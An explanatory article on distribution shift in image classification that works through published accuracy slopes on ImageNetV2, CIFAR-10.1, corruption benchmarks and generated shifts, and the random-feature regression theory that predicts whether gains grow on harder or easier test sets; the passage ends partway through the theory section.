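# Hard and easy distribution shifts: when accuracy gains on the original test set grow or shrink on shifted data

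## What the slope measures

Researchers usually judge an image classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A classifier that does well on one collection of test images often does worse on another, even when both show the same kinds of object. But when researchers test many classifiers on the same two collections, the two scores tend to rise together, and in a plot the classifiers often fall close to a straight line. The slope of that line is the number of percentage points by which accuracy on the second collection rises for each point gained on the first, so gains grow if the slope is above one and shrink if it is below one. Researchers have found both kinds of slope and have proposed competing explanations for them.

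### Test sets and shifted test sets

A classifier learns from a training set of examples with correct labels. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training. Two image collections are common in this subject, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers report accuracy on 50,000 others, which are officially the "validation set" but are used as a test set. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with colour images 32 pixels square in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

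A test score supports a conclusion about new data only under certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three that together suffice: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. "Distribution" here means the process that generates images and labels, including all its probabilities. When the conditions hold, the score estimates how well the model would do on further examples from the same distribution. It is not guaranteed to do so for photographs from a different decade or camera.

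A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions behind the training data and the test data. In one kind, covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. For example, including more photographs taken at night in a new test set causes a covariate shift if any given photograph would still receive the same label as before. If the new annotators are also stricter about what counts as a mug, the relation of labels to inputs has changed too, so this is no longer a covariate shift.

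Researchers obtain shifted test sets in two main ways. One is to apply corruptions to existing images, which are artificial changes such as noise, blur, fog or the removal of colour. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five levels of severity, and named the result CIFAR-10-C. The other way is to collect new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models still scored lower on the new versions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

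In the simplest sense, a shifted test set is harder if the models being tested score lower on it than on the original. This definition doesn't specify what about the images makes the models fail.

### One point for each model

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compare many models on a scatter plot. They train the models on the same dataset, varying the type of model, the random seed, the training procedure and the amount of data, then test each model on the original and shifted test sets. Each model is a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal is equally accurate on both test sets, and one below it is less accurate on the shifted set.

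Older theory gives little reason to expect a line. Its guarantees typically have the form

|original accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions,

which confines the points to a band around the diagonal. Within the band two models with equal original accuracy could still end up far apart. Where a line does fit, it reads

shifted accuracy = slope × original accuracy + intercept.

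The slope is the change in shifted accuracy per unit change in original accuracy. The intercept is the shifted accuracy that the line assigns to a model with an original accuracy of zero. It sets the height of the line but is not the size of the accuracy drop.

In a hypothetical example, model A scores 70% on the original test set and model B scores 80%. On a harder test set, A scores 64%. If the slope is 1.2, B's ten-point lead grows to twelve points, and B scores 76%. If the slope is 0.8, the lead shrinks to eight points, and B scores 72%. The table also applies these two slopes to a test set on which both models score higher than on the original.

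| Shifted test set | Slope | Intercept | A (originally 70%) | B (originally 80%) | Distance from original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 1.2 | −20 | 64% | 76% | A 6 points below, B 4 below |
| Harder | 0.8 | +8 | 64% | 72% | A 6 points below, B 8 below |
| Easier | 1.2 | −8 | 76% | 88% | A 6 points above, B 8 above |
| Easier | 0.8 | +20 | 76% | 84% | A 6 points above, B 4 above |

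The gap between the two accuracies narrows in the top and bottom rows and widens in the middle two. The reason is visible once one subtracts original accuracy from both sides of the equation:

shifted accuracy − original accuracy = (slope − 1) × original accuracy + intercept.

With a slope above one, shifted accuracy minus original accuracy rises as models improve. This narrows the gap if the shifted test set is harder, because the difference starts out negative and moves toward zero. With a slope below one, the difference falls, which narrows the gap only if shifted accuracy starts out higher than original accuracy. Describing a slope above one as a sign that better models are more robust, as people sometimes do, is therefore accurate only for harder test sets.

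### Drop, ranking and gain

The slope describes how steeply the line tilts, while the average drop depends on where the line lies over the range of models tested. Model A loses six points in both of the first two rows of the table, although the slope is 1.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. A shift that lowered every model's accuracy by exactly 30 points would be severe, but its slope would be one.

Any positive slope, whether 0.8 or 1.2, preserves the ranking of models that lie exactly on a line. Rankings change when the points scatter around the line or show no clear linear trend. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with twelve models whose main network learned from unlabeled images. On ImageNet, DINO came first with 75.1% and MoCo third with 74.4%, and both kept those places on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet Rendition, a test set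 with unusual image styles among other changes, MoCo came first with 24.4% and DINO seventh with 18.9%.

Even on ImageNetV2, some models with similar accuracy swapped ranks. SimCLR beat PCL on the original images, 67.5% to 66.8%, but trailed it on the new ones, 52.8% to 53.3%. That half-point gap is small given that ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images. For a test set of that size, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval around a single accuracy at up to one point on either side. The twelve models also span less than nine points of original accuracy, so small deviations from the line can reorder them. A line may fit a wide range of models very well and still be of little help in choosing between two with nearly equal accuracy.

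The slope is calculated by comparing different models, so it predicts how much a new or improved model will gain on shifted data only if that model also falls on the line. Some models do not. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what the line through standard models predicts from its original accuracy. Moving a model up the line usefully raises its shifted accuracy but does not increase its effective robustness.

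### The probit scale

The slopes so far are on the percentage-point scale, which uses untransformed accuracies from 0 to 100%. As Miller and colleagues point out, a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The line in the third row of the table reaches 100% shifted accuracy at an original accuracy of 90%, and would place any better model above 100%. The line in the first row gives negative shifted accuracies to models that score below about 17% on the original test set.

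Their remedy is to convert both accuracies before plotting them. The probit of an accuracy p is

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ undoes that function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, an accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28, and 99% becomes 2.33. There is no upper or lower limit, since the probit grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100% and falls without bound as it approaches zero. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 59% covers 0.23 units, while going from 90% to 99%, also nine points, covers 1.04.

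A line on the probit scale has the same form as before, with converted accuracies in place of the raw ones:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + intercept.

The slope on the probit scale generally differs from the slope in percentage points. In the first row of the table, the original accuracies of 70% and 80% become 0.52 and 0.84, and the shifted accuracies of 64% and 76% become 0.36 and 0.71. The slope is then about 1.10, compared with 1.2 in percentage points. Comparing error counts gives a third answer. Out of 100 images, A gets 30 wrong and B gets 20 wrong on the original test set, and they get 36 and 24 wrong on the shifted one. B makes a third fewer errors than A on both, so by this measure its advantage has not grown. All three calculations are correct, so a slope means little unless the reader knows its scale.

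### How regular the lines are

The usual measure of how closely points follow a line is R², the share of the vertical variation that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line. On the probit scale, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, over 1,060 models, and 0.996 for ImageNetV2, over 219 models.

These figures are more striking because the models vary so much. The CIFAR-10 collection includes nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images, and random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. It also includes logistic regression and support vector machines on raw pixels, and many convolutional neural networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The older methods lie on the same line as the newer ones, at lower accuracies.

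The researchers also changed one thing at a time. They tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data, cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000, and varied the settings for model size and training. These changes moved the points up or down the line, but the points stayed close to it.

The pattern also appears on test sets that do not imitate the original. The R² was 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs, where the shifted test set came from later years and the score was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Some other shifts, including certain kinds of added noise, showed a loose trend or none.

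The probit scale improves the fit slightly. For ImageNetV2 and for CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, R² is 0.98 on the percentage-point scale and rounds to 1.0 on the probit scale. The difference is easiest to see when the accuracies span a wide range. Over a narrow range, the relationship looks linear on both scales, so a good fit is no reason to prefer one scale's slope over the other's.

The regularity holds for the models that people train in practice, but it isn't mathematically necessary, and a different population of models could break it. Miller and colleagues note that one can make a good classifier guess at random on some share of the images. Varying that share produces models that fall on a straight line on the percentage-point scale and therefore on a curve on the probit scale.

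*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes whose strength varies continuously, again finds that original and shifted accuracy are correlated, with smaller drops for larger models. *BioBench* (2025) compares 46 pre-trained vision models on ImageNet and on nine scientific image tasks. ImageNet accuracy explains only about a third of the variation in performance on the scientific tasks (R² of 0.34), and in roughly 22% of model pairs, the model with the better ImageNet score does worse on them. Because these are new tasks rather than the ImageNet task on altered images, the result shows a limit to where the linear trend applies but does not contradict it.

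A close linear fit does not determine the slope, since points can lie close to a steep line or a shallow one. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proposed that the slope is at least one when the shift is hard and at most one when it is easy. They proved this rule for the errors of a simplified mathematical model and illustrated it with the accuracies of ImageNet classifiers on greyscale images (hard) and on images about which annotators strongly agree (easy). Whether the rule holds for real classifiers depends on the scale used to measure the slope and on the meaning of "hard", which they define by the directions in which the test inputs vary rather than by the number of images that the models get wrong.

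## Slopes measured on replicated, filtered and corrupted image sets

Testing the rule that Tripuraneni and colleagues proposed requires slopes from many kinds of shift. Recht and colleagues provide detailed accuracies, though they were studying whether a decade of work on the same test images had inflated the reported scores.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a much larger collection of small pictures, and paid students picked out the valid ones. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the same collection, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team picked out the valid images this time. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

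To replicate ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the year after July 2012, when the final ImageNet data came out. They extended the period to two years for classes with too few images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet, and could then favour images that such models already recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

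Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and selected every image that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid contained at least six images from the original test set, so the team could compare old and new images using the same workers' judgments.

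For the main version, MatchedFrequency, the team reproduced the selection frequencies of the original images class by class, because matching only the overall average would have hidden large differences between classes. Images of African elephants tended to have frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while images of metal nails had much lower ones because workers often confused them with fingernails. For each class, the team estimated the share of original images in each of five frequency bands, then drew ten new images in the same proportions.

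Finally, the researchers inspected every image and replaced those that were wrong, near-duplicates or looked unlike the originals. At one stage, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. This review raised one network's accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop on the new test set. The accuracies already lay close to a line on the first version of that test set, before any review.

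On the percentage-point scale, the fitted lines are

CIFAR-10.1 accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Both new test sets are harder than the originals and both slopes exceed one, so the accuracy drop shrinks as models improve.

The best network's lead over a weaker model grew much more on the replicated CIFAR-10 test set than on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that uses randomly generated image features, an approach older than deep networks, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best network fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. On ImageNet, the 2012 network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the lead grew only from 26.4 points to 28.2. If the linear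 trend on ImageNet continued, a model with 100% accuracy on the original test set would reach only about 91% on ImageNetV2.

These are top-1 accuracies, which count only a model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. In top-5 accuracy, AlexNet fell from 79.1% to 67.4% and the best network from 96.2% to 90.1%, so the best network's lead grew from 17.1 points to 22.7, a factor of 1.33. The factor was only 1.07 in top-1 accuracy for the same models and images, so the slope depends on the scoring rule as well as on the images.

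### Reused test sets and diminishing returns

Recht and colleagues split the drop between the two test sets into three parts:

original accuracy − shifted accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of a model's original score that comes from tuning on the original test images. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on the original distribution and on the new one. Sampling error depends on which images were drawn for the new set. With 10,000 images, it stays within about two points at 99.99% confidence, so it cannot explain a drop of ten points or more.

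The measured slopes are above one, the opposite of what adaptivity would produce. For about a decade, researchers had compared models on the same test images and kept the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes may have helped only on those images. Later models come after more rounds of such tuning. If tuning explained their progress, part of it would vanish on new images, and the slope would fall below one. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would level off or decline while the original score kept rising. CIFAR-10 has the steeper slope, although experiments on it take less compute and it has probably seen more tuning.

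The team also ran a cross-validation experiment. They set aside five groups of 50,000 images from the ImageNet training set and trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, five times. Each time, they tested it on one group and moved the original test images into the training data. Top-5 accuracy on the five groups was between 92.55% and 92.62%, almost the same as on the original test set (92.5%) and far above ImageNetV2 (84.7%). If tuning to the test images had inflated the original score by several points, accuracy on the five groups should have been lower. The team acknowledges that researchers may have tuned their methods to the training images too, which weakens this evidence.

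These results do not rule out every form of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues note, adaptivity could lower every model's accuracy by about the same number of points, which would leave the slope unchanged. Comparing the slope with one also assumes that the new images alone would produce a slope of one. If they would have produced a slope of 1.3, a measured slope of 1.11 would be consistent with some diminishing returns. Settling the matter would take a new test set from exactly the original distribution, which is impossible because the Mechanical Turk workforce of 2010 to 2012 cannot be recruited again.

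### Three ways of choosing the images

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people select images had caused the drop, so they built two more test sets from the same candidates. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images from each class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images with the highest selection frequencies in each class.

The average selection frequency is 0.71 for the original test set, 0.73 for MatchedFrequency, 0.85 for Threshold0.7 and 0.93 for TopImages. Compared with the original, average top-1 accuracy was 11.8 points lower on MatchedFrequency, 3.2 points lower on Threshold0.7 and 2.1 points higher on TopImages. Changing the selection rule alone therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the whole spread among the study's convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet and the SqueezeNets, small networks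 with accuracy similar to AlexNet's.

Recht and colleagues plot lines for the two additional sets but give no equations for them. They do list every model's accuracy. The table below gives ordinary least-squares slopes calculated from these accuracies, on the percentage-point scale, for three choices of models. The 1.11 for MatchedFrequency in the first row reproduces the published slope.

| Models in the fit | MatchedFrequency | Threshold0.7 | TopImages |
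|---|---|---|---|
| 64 convolutional networks | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| The same, without AlexNet and two SqueezeNets | 1.19 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 64 convolutional networks and three Fisher-vector models | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The slopes for the 64 networks match the predicted pattern if a test set counts as hard when accuracy falls and easy when it rises. The two harder sets have slopes above one, and the easier set has a slope below one. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about 1.08 to 1.11 for Threshold0.7 and 0.94 to 0.98 for TopImages. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the networks as independent when many have closely related designs and all are tested on the same 10,000 images.

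The size of the accuracy drop is largely unrelated to the slope here. The models lose almost four times as many points on MatchedFrequency as on Threshold0.7, yet the two slopes are nearly equal.

The last row of the table shows that the slopes depend on which models are included. Fisher vectors are an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches before classifying the image. The three Fisher-vector models score between 21% and 35% on the original test set, far below the networks. Adding them moves the MatchedFrequency slope below one and the TopImages slope above one, the reverse of the predicted pattern. The implementation is weaker than the best published one, so these models don't reliably show how well the older method performs. But if a single straight line describes all 67 models, three of them should not reverse the result. Recht and colleagues found that the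 probit scale fits this wide range better.

All 64 networks score higher on TopImages than on the original test set, while the three Fisher-vector models score 0.1 to 0.9 points lower, a difference within the sampling error. Images that people readily agree on are easier for the networks, but apparently not for these older models.

### Greyscale images and TopImages

In an illustrative plot by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the slope is above one for greyscale images and below one for TopImages, the easy set. The data come from Recht and colleagues and from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a larger survey of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

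The plot has no slope values. The calculated slope of 0.96 agrees with the plotted direction for TopImages but is very close to one. AlexNet trails the best network by 26.4 points on the original test set and by 25.7 on TopImages, so the lead shrinks by 0.7 points. This is a much weaker effect than the growth of the lead on CIFAR-10.1.

One hard shift and one easy shift are also very little evidence. If slopes were equally likely to be above or below one regardless of hardness, two shifts would still fit the prediction a quarter of the time. The two test sets also differ in more than hardness, since Greyscale changes the pixels of the original photographs, while TopImages consists of new photographs that people chose.

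In the theory, the labels "hard" and "easy" depend on the directions in which the test inputs vary. In the plot, the hard set is a corruption and the easy set has high agreement among annotators, but neither fact shows that the inputs vary in the directions the theory requires. Judged by agreement, Threshold0.7 should also count as easy, because its average selection frequency is 0.85, well above the original test set's 0.71. Yet the networks do worse on it, and the slope is 1.10. Either agreement is a poor guide to easiness in the theory's sense, or the rule fails for this test set. Bias in the measured selection frequencies might explain part of the mismatch.

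Tripuraneni and colleagues make a modest claim for this evidence. They describe the earlier data as supporting the prediction qualitatively.

### Corruptions by type and severity

Corruptions seem well suited to a broader test because researchers can apply many types at controlled strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who also built an ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C called ImageNet-C, proposed a measure that is closely related to the slope. For each type of corruption, they add up the increase in a model's error over the five levels of severity and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

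relative corruption error = model's total increase in error ÷ AlexNet's total increase in error.

If the ratio is one, the model and AlexNet lose the same number of points on average, so the line through the two models has a slope of one on the percentage-point scale. If a model with higher original accuracy than AlexNet has a ratio above one, it loses more points than AlexNet and the slope is below one. If its ratio is below one, it loses fewer points and the slope is above one.

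Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to the later ResNet family. Recht and colleagues report that ResNet-50 scores almost 20 points higher than AlexNet on the original test set, so its lead on the corrupted images must be roughly as large. On average, the corrupted images are much harder than the originals, but the slope is still close to one.

An average slope can hide large differences between corruptions. If researchers test the same models on several corruptions and average the accuracies, the slope of the resulting line on the percentage-point scale is exactly the mean of the separate slopes. A mean of one could come from slopes that are all near one, or from an even mix of 0.7 and 1.3. Testing the rule for hard shifts would therefore require the separate slopes.

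The slope also depends on the severity of the corruption. With no corruption, shifted accuracy equals original accuracy, so the slope is one. If the noise is so strong that nothing of the image remains, every model can only guess and the slope is zero. Noise can therefore produce a slope above one only at intermediate strengths, and adding more noise must eventually flatten the line.

Taori and colleagues average the accuracies on 38 corruptions and again find a linear trend among models with standard training. Their main text plots the line but does not report its slope. They fit the line after a logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches accuracies near 0 and 100% much as the probit does, so its slope is not comparable with the 1.69 or 1.11 of Recht and colleagues.

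The line is fit only to the 78 standard models. Models trained specifically to resist corruptions often lie well above it, so including them would change the line. Such training has little effect on other shifts. For non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only 0.24.

For the kinds of noise on which Miller and co-authors found no clear line, a slope may mean very little anyway.

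### ImageNet-A and other very hard sets

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by collecting labeled photographs from Flickr and other sites and keeping only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The test set covers 200 of the ImageNet classes, so random guessing gives 0.5% accuracy.

Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on ImageNet-A bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models with lower original accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and gains in their original accuracy barely raise that score. Above ResNet-50, each additional point of original accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They therefore fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

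Much of this bend comes from how the test set was made. It contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and weaker models tend to misclassify them too. A stronger model makes different errors and can quickly gain accuracy on images that were hard for ResNet-50 but not hard in general. The same thing happened with Swag, a language test built by similar filtering. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%, about the level of a human expert. A test set filtered against one model is hard for that model and others of its time, but may not be hard for later ones.

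Original accuracy also has little room to rise in this comparison. The stronger models already score above 90% on the 200 classes, while their scores on ImageNet-A are still low. Original accuracy is similarly high for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test set of video frames in the survey that uses 30 broad classes. In that plot, accuracies run from about 93% to 99% on the original images and from about 50% to 90% on the frames. One point on the original images must therefore correspond to several points on the frames, although the main text lists no slope. A very steep line on the percentage-point scale may be due more to original accuracy being close to 100% than to the shift.

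ImageNet-A is a harder test set with no single slope. Results from the weaker models alone would seem to contradict the rule for hard shifts, while results from the stronger models alone would seem to strongly confirm it. Tripuraneni and colleagues do not make predictions about test sets filtered to keep images that a particular classifier gets wrong. Such filtering also makes the test set depend on a model, whereas their definition of hardness refers only to the inputs.

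### Twenty-three generated shifts

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to create ImageNet-style pictures with one specified change, such as placing a dog on a beach or a plate in the grass.

Ordinary prompts are too imprecise for this purpose. When asked for plates, Stable Diffusion mostly draws empty ones, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. The team therefore used Textual Inversion, which learns an artificial word for each class from its ImageNet training images. They put that word into prompts and used CLIP, a model that scores how well images match captions, to filter out pictures that seemed to lack the object or the intended change.

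A shift is easy to misidentify, as the plate results show. A classifier scored 2% on images generated from ordinary prompts for a plate in the grass. Its accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when the prompts used the learned word. It dropped to 6% on generated images of empty plates, so the missing food caused most of the failure and the grass much less.

For each of 23 shifts, Vendrow and colleagues tested many classifiers and calculated the average drop in accuracy and the slope of the fitted line. The two were largely independent. Placing objects in water caused a similar drop to photographing them in studio lighting, but the slope was higher for water. In general, lighting changes had lower slopes than background changes, and changes to the object itself, such as its colour, were in between. The results for pencil sketches and embroidery were far from those for all the other shifts.

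This is the most direct evidence that the size of the drop does not determine the slope, and it suggests that some harder test sets have slopes below one. Vendrow and colleagues describe performance under lighting changes as static whatever a model's original accuracy, which fits poorly with a slope near or above one. However, they give the values only as points in a plot and did not measure how the inputs vary. The result counts against the idea that lower accuracy implies a steeper line, but it does not test the rule of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

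The CLIP filter passed about 80% of the pictures with grass and 60% of those with water. If it rejects the pictures in which an object is hardest to recognise, the remaining ones understate the drop in accuracy and may alter the slope. "Original accuracy" here is measured on generated pictures without a specified change, not on real ImageNet photographs.

### Newer models and the available slopes

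The two published slopes were fitted to classifiers from 2018 or earlier, and by 2020 the ImageNetV2 line had proved too shallow at high accuracy. Its equation predicts a drop of at least about nine points, even for a model with perfect original accuracy. EfficientNet-L2, a network with additional training on 300 million images, dropped only 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues' curve through standard models predicts a drop of 8.6 points for this network, which is also below the line's minimum. On the percentage-point scale, the trend must therefore steepen as accuracy rises.

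Results from 2025 do not include comparable slopes. In *CNS-Bench*, accuracy dropped less for larger models, which suggests a slope above one if those models also had higher original accuracy.

The last table collects the evidence, but only its first four rows give numerical slopes for an entire group of models. Those slopes match the predicted direction if we treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of a harder test set. However, all four test sets come from the same team, and three come from the same pool of photographs. The average changes for the ImageNetV2 sets include the three Fisher-vector models, but the slopes do not.

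| Shift | Average accuracy change | Slope | Scale | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Average missing; drops of 3 to 15 points | 1.69 | Percentage-point | Random features to 2018 networks | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | −11.8 points | 1.11 | Percentage-point | 64 convolutional networks | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 | −3.2 points | 1.10 (calculated) | Percentage-point | 64 convolutional networks | Recht and colleagues |
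| ImageNetV2, TopImages | +2.1 points | 0.96 (calculated) | Percentage-point | 64 convolutional networks | Recht and colleagues |
| Greyscale ImageNet | Missing | Above one; value missing | Missing | ImageNet classifiers | Tripuraneni and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, average | Missing | Near one (inferred from relative corruption error) | Percentage-point | AlexNet to ResNets | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
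| CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, by type and severity | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 38 corruptions, averaged | Missing | Line plotted; value missing | Logit | 78 standard models | Taori and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | Missing | Near zero below ResNet-50; at least 8 above it | Percentage-point | ImageNet classifiers | Taori and colleagues |
| 23 generated shifts | Plotted; values missing | Plotted; values missing | Missing | ImageNet classifiers | Vendrow and colleagues |

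## How changes in input covariance predict the slope

The rule of Tripuraneni and colleagues depends on how the test inputs vary, but the last table doesn't include that measurement for any of its slopes. The rule is a theorem about regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, and it concerns models simple enough for their error to be written as a formula.

### Data and models in the theory

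An input is a list of n₀ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. Test inputs also follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, but with a different covariance matrix, Σ*. The number to predict is

y = β·x/√n₀ + noise,

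where x is the input and β is a list of n₀ coefficients, chosen at random with no preferred direction. The noise has variance σ². Because β stays the same at test time, only the inputs shift, which makes this a covariate shift. The test error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free target.

The models are random-feature regressions, which are neural networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The layer's width, n₁, is the number of features. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training fits only the weights that combine the features into a prediction, and may include a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The main result concerns the limit in which this penalty shrinks to zero.

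With m training examples, Tripuraneni and colleagues let m, n₀ and n₁ grow without bound while two ratios stay fixed:

φ = n₀/m and ψ = n₀/n₁.

The quotient φ/ψ equals n₁/m, the number of features per training example. In this limit, chance fluctuations average out and the error converges to a value that depends only on the ratios φ and ψ, the noise, the nonlinear function and the two covariance matrices. Random-feature models can learn only the linear part of a target in this regime, so assuming a linear target loses little generality. Simulations with 512 input dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

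### Strong and weak directions

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the inputs vary without correlation. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, λ. A direction with a large λ is "strong" in the training data, and one with a small λ is "weak". In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies a lot between images, while the contrast between two neighbouring pixels varies much less.

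The overlap coefficient r is the variance of the test inputs along the same training eigenvector v, so r = vᵀΣ*v. Without a shift, r equals λ for every eigenvector. The test data may have different eigenvectors, but the theory uses only their variance along the training eigenvectors. If several training eigenvectors share one value of λ, only their average r matters.

Ordinary linear regression shows why these two numbers matter. With more than n₀ + 1 training examples and no penalty, its test error is

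σ² × n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) × average of r/λ.

The estimated coefficients are right on average, so all of the error comes from noise. The less the training inputs vary along a direction, the more uncertain its coefficient is, with uncertainty proportional to 1/λ. The direction's contribution to the test error is that uncertainty multiplied by r. A shift therefore increases the error most when it adds test variance in directions where the training inputs varied little.

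Without a shift, the average of r/λ is one. For linear regressions that differ only in the number of training examples, shifted error therefore equals original error times the average of r/λ. The points lie on a line through the origin whose slope is this average, so a harder test set is equivalent to a steeper slope. This equivalence does not hold for random-feature models.

### The definition of hard and easy shifts

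Tripuraneni and colleagues generalise from linear regression with a definition that compares two shifts of the same training distribution. Shift 1 is easier than shift 2, and shift 2 is harder than shift 1, if two conditions hold:

- the ratio r₁/r₂ never decreases as λ increases, and
- the average of r₁ is no larger than the average of r₂.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the overlap coefficients of the two shifts. A shift is easy if it is easier than no shift, meaning that r/λ never decreases from weak to strong directions and the total test variance is no larger than in training. It is hard if r/λ never increases from weak to strong directions and the total test variance is no smaller than in training. "Easier" and "harder" include equality, so no shift counts as both easy and hard.

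Many of the results are simpler when the training and test inputs have the same total variance. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider this realistic because practitioners usually standardise their inputs and many networks contain layers that do something similar. With equal totals, a hard shift moves test variance from strong directions to weak ones, and an easy shift moves it the other way.

The definition describes the test inputs relative to the training inputs. It doesn't involve labels, a model or accuracy, so a theorem is needed to connect it to errors.

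### Why models of different width lie on a line

The error formula contains a constant κ, which determines how much a model learns along each direction. On average, a model misses the share

g(λ) = φ/(φ + κλ)

of the true coefficient along a direction with training variance λ. This share is near one in very weak directions and smaller in strong ones. Two averages over all directions summarise the consequences:

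I = average of λ × g(λ)

I* = average of r × g(λ).

I and I* both measure how much the model has failed to learn. I weights each direction by its variance in the training data, and I* weights it by its variance in the test data.

One further constant, ω, represents the nonlinear part of the features, which behaves like noise in this limit. It is zero for a linear function and 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, for ReLU when the average training variance is one. With more features than training examples and no ridge penalty, κ is the positive solution of

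κ = 1/(ω + I),

where I itself depends on κ. Width does not appear in this equation. For equal total variances, the errors are

original error = A + ψ/(φ − ψ) × κ(σ² + I)(ω + I)

shifted error = A* + ψ/(φ − ψ) × κ(σ² + I)(ω + I*).

A and A* are the errors of an infinitely wide model, so they do not depend on width either. Width therefore enters only through the factor ψ/(φ − ψ), which equals m/(n₁ − m). The factor is 1 for a model with twice as many features as training examples and 0.1 for one with eleven times as many.

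Solving the first equation for this factor and inserting the result into the second gives a straight line:

shifted error = slope × original error + (A* − slope × A)

slope = (ω + I*)/(ω + I).

When the total variances are equal, this is Proposition 5.6 of Tripuraneni and colleagues. Label noise affects the intercept but not the slope. The slope is the reduction in shifted error for each unit of reduction in original error.

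It remains to show that a hard shift makes I* at least as large as I. The difference is

I* − I = average of (r − λ) × g(λ).

Under a hard shift with equal total variance, r/λ falls as λ grows, and r and λ have the same average. So r is at least λ up to some value of λ and at most λ beyond it. The shift therefore moves test variance from strong directions to weak ones, where the model misses a larger share of the coefficient. Since total variance does not change, moving it to weak directions makes I* at least I and the slope at least one. Under an easy shift, every step reverses, so the slope is at most one.

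### An example with two variances

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the theory with a family of distributions that has only two training variances. In the case they plot for the linear trend, a quarter of the directions have variance 3 and the rest have variance 1/3, so the average is 1. The test variance in each direction is proportional to the training variance λ raised to a power θ, and the total test variance is held fixed. There is no shift when θ = 1, a hard shift when θ < 1 and an easy shift when θ > 1.

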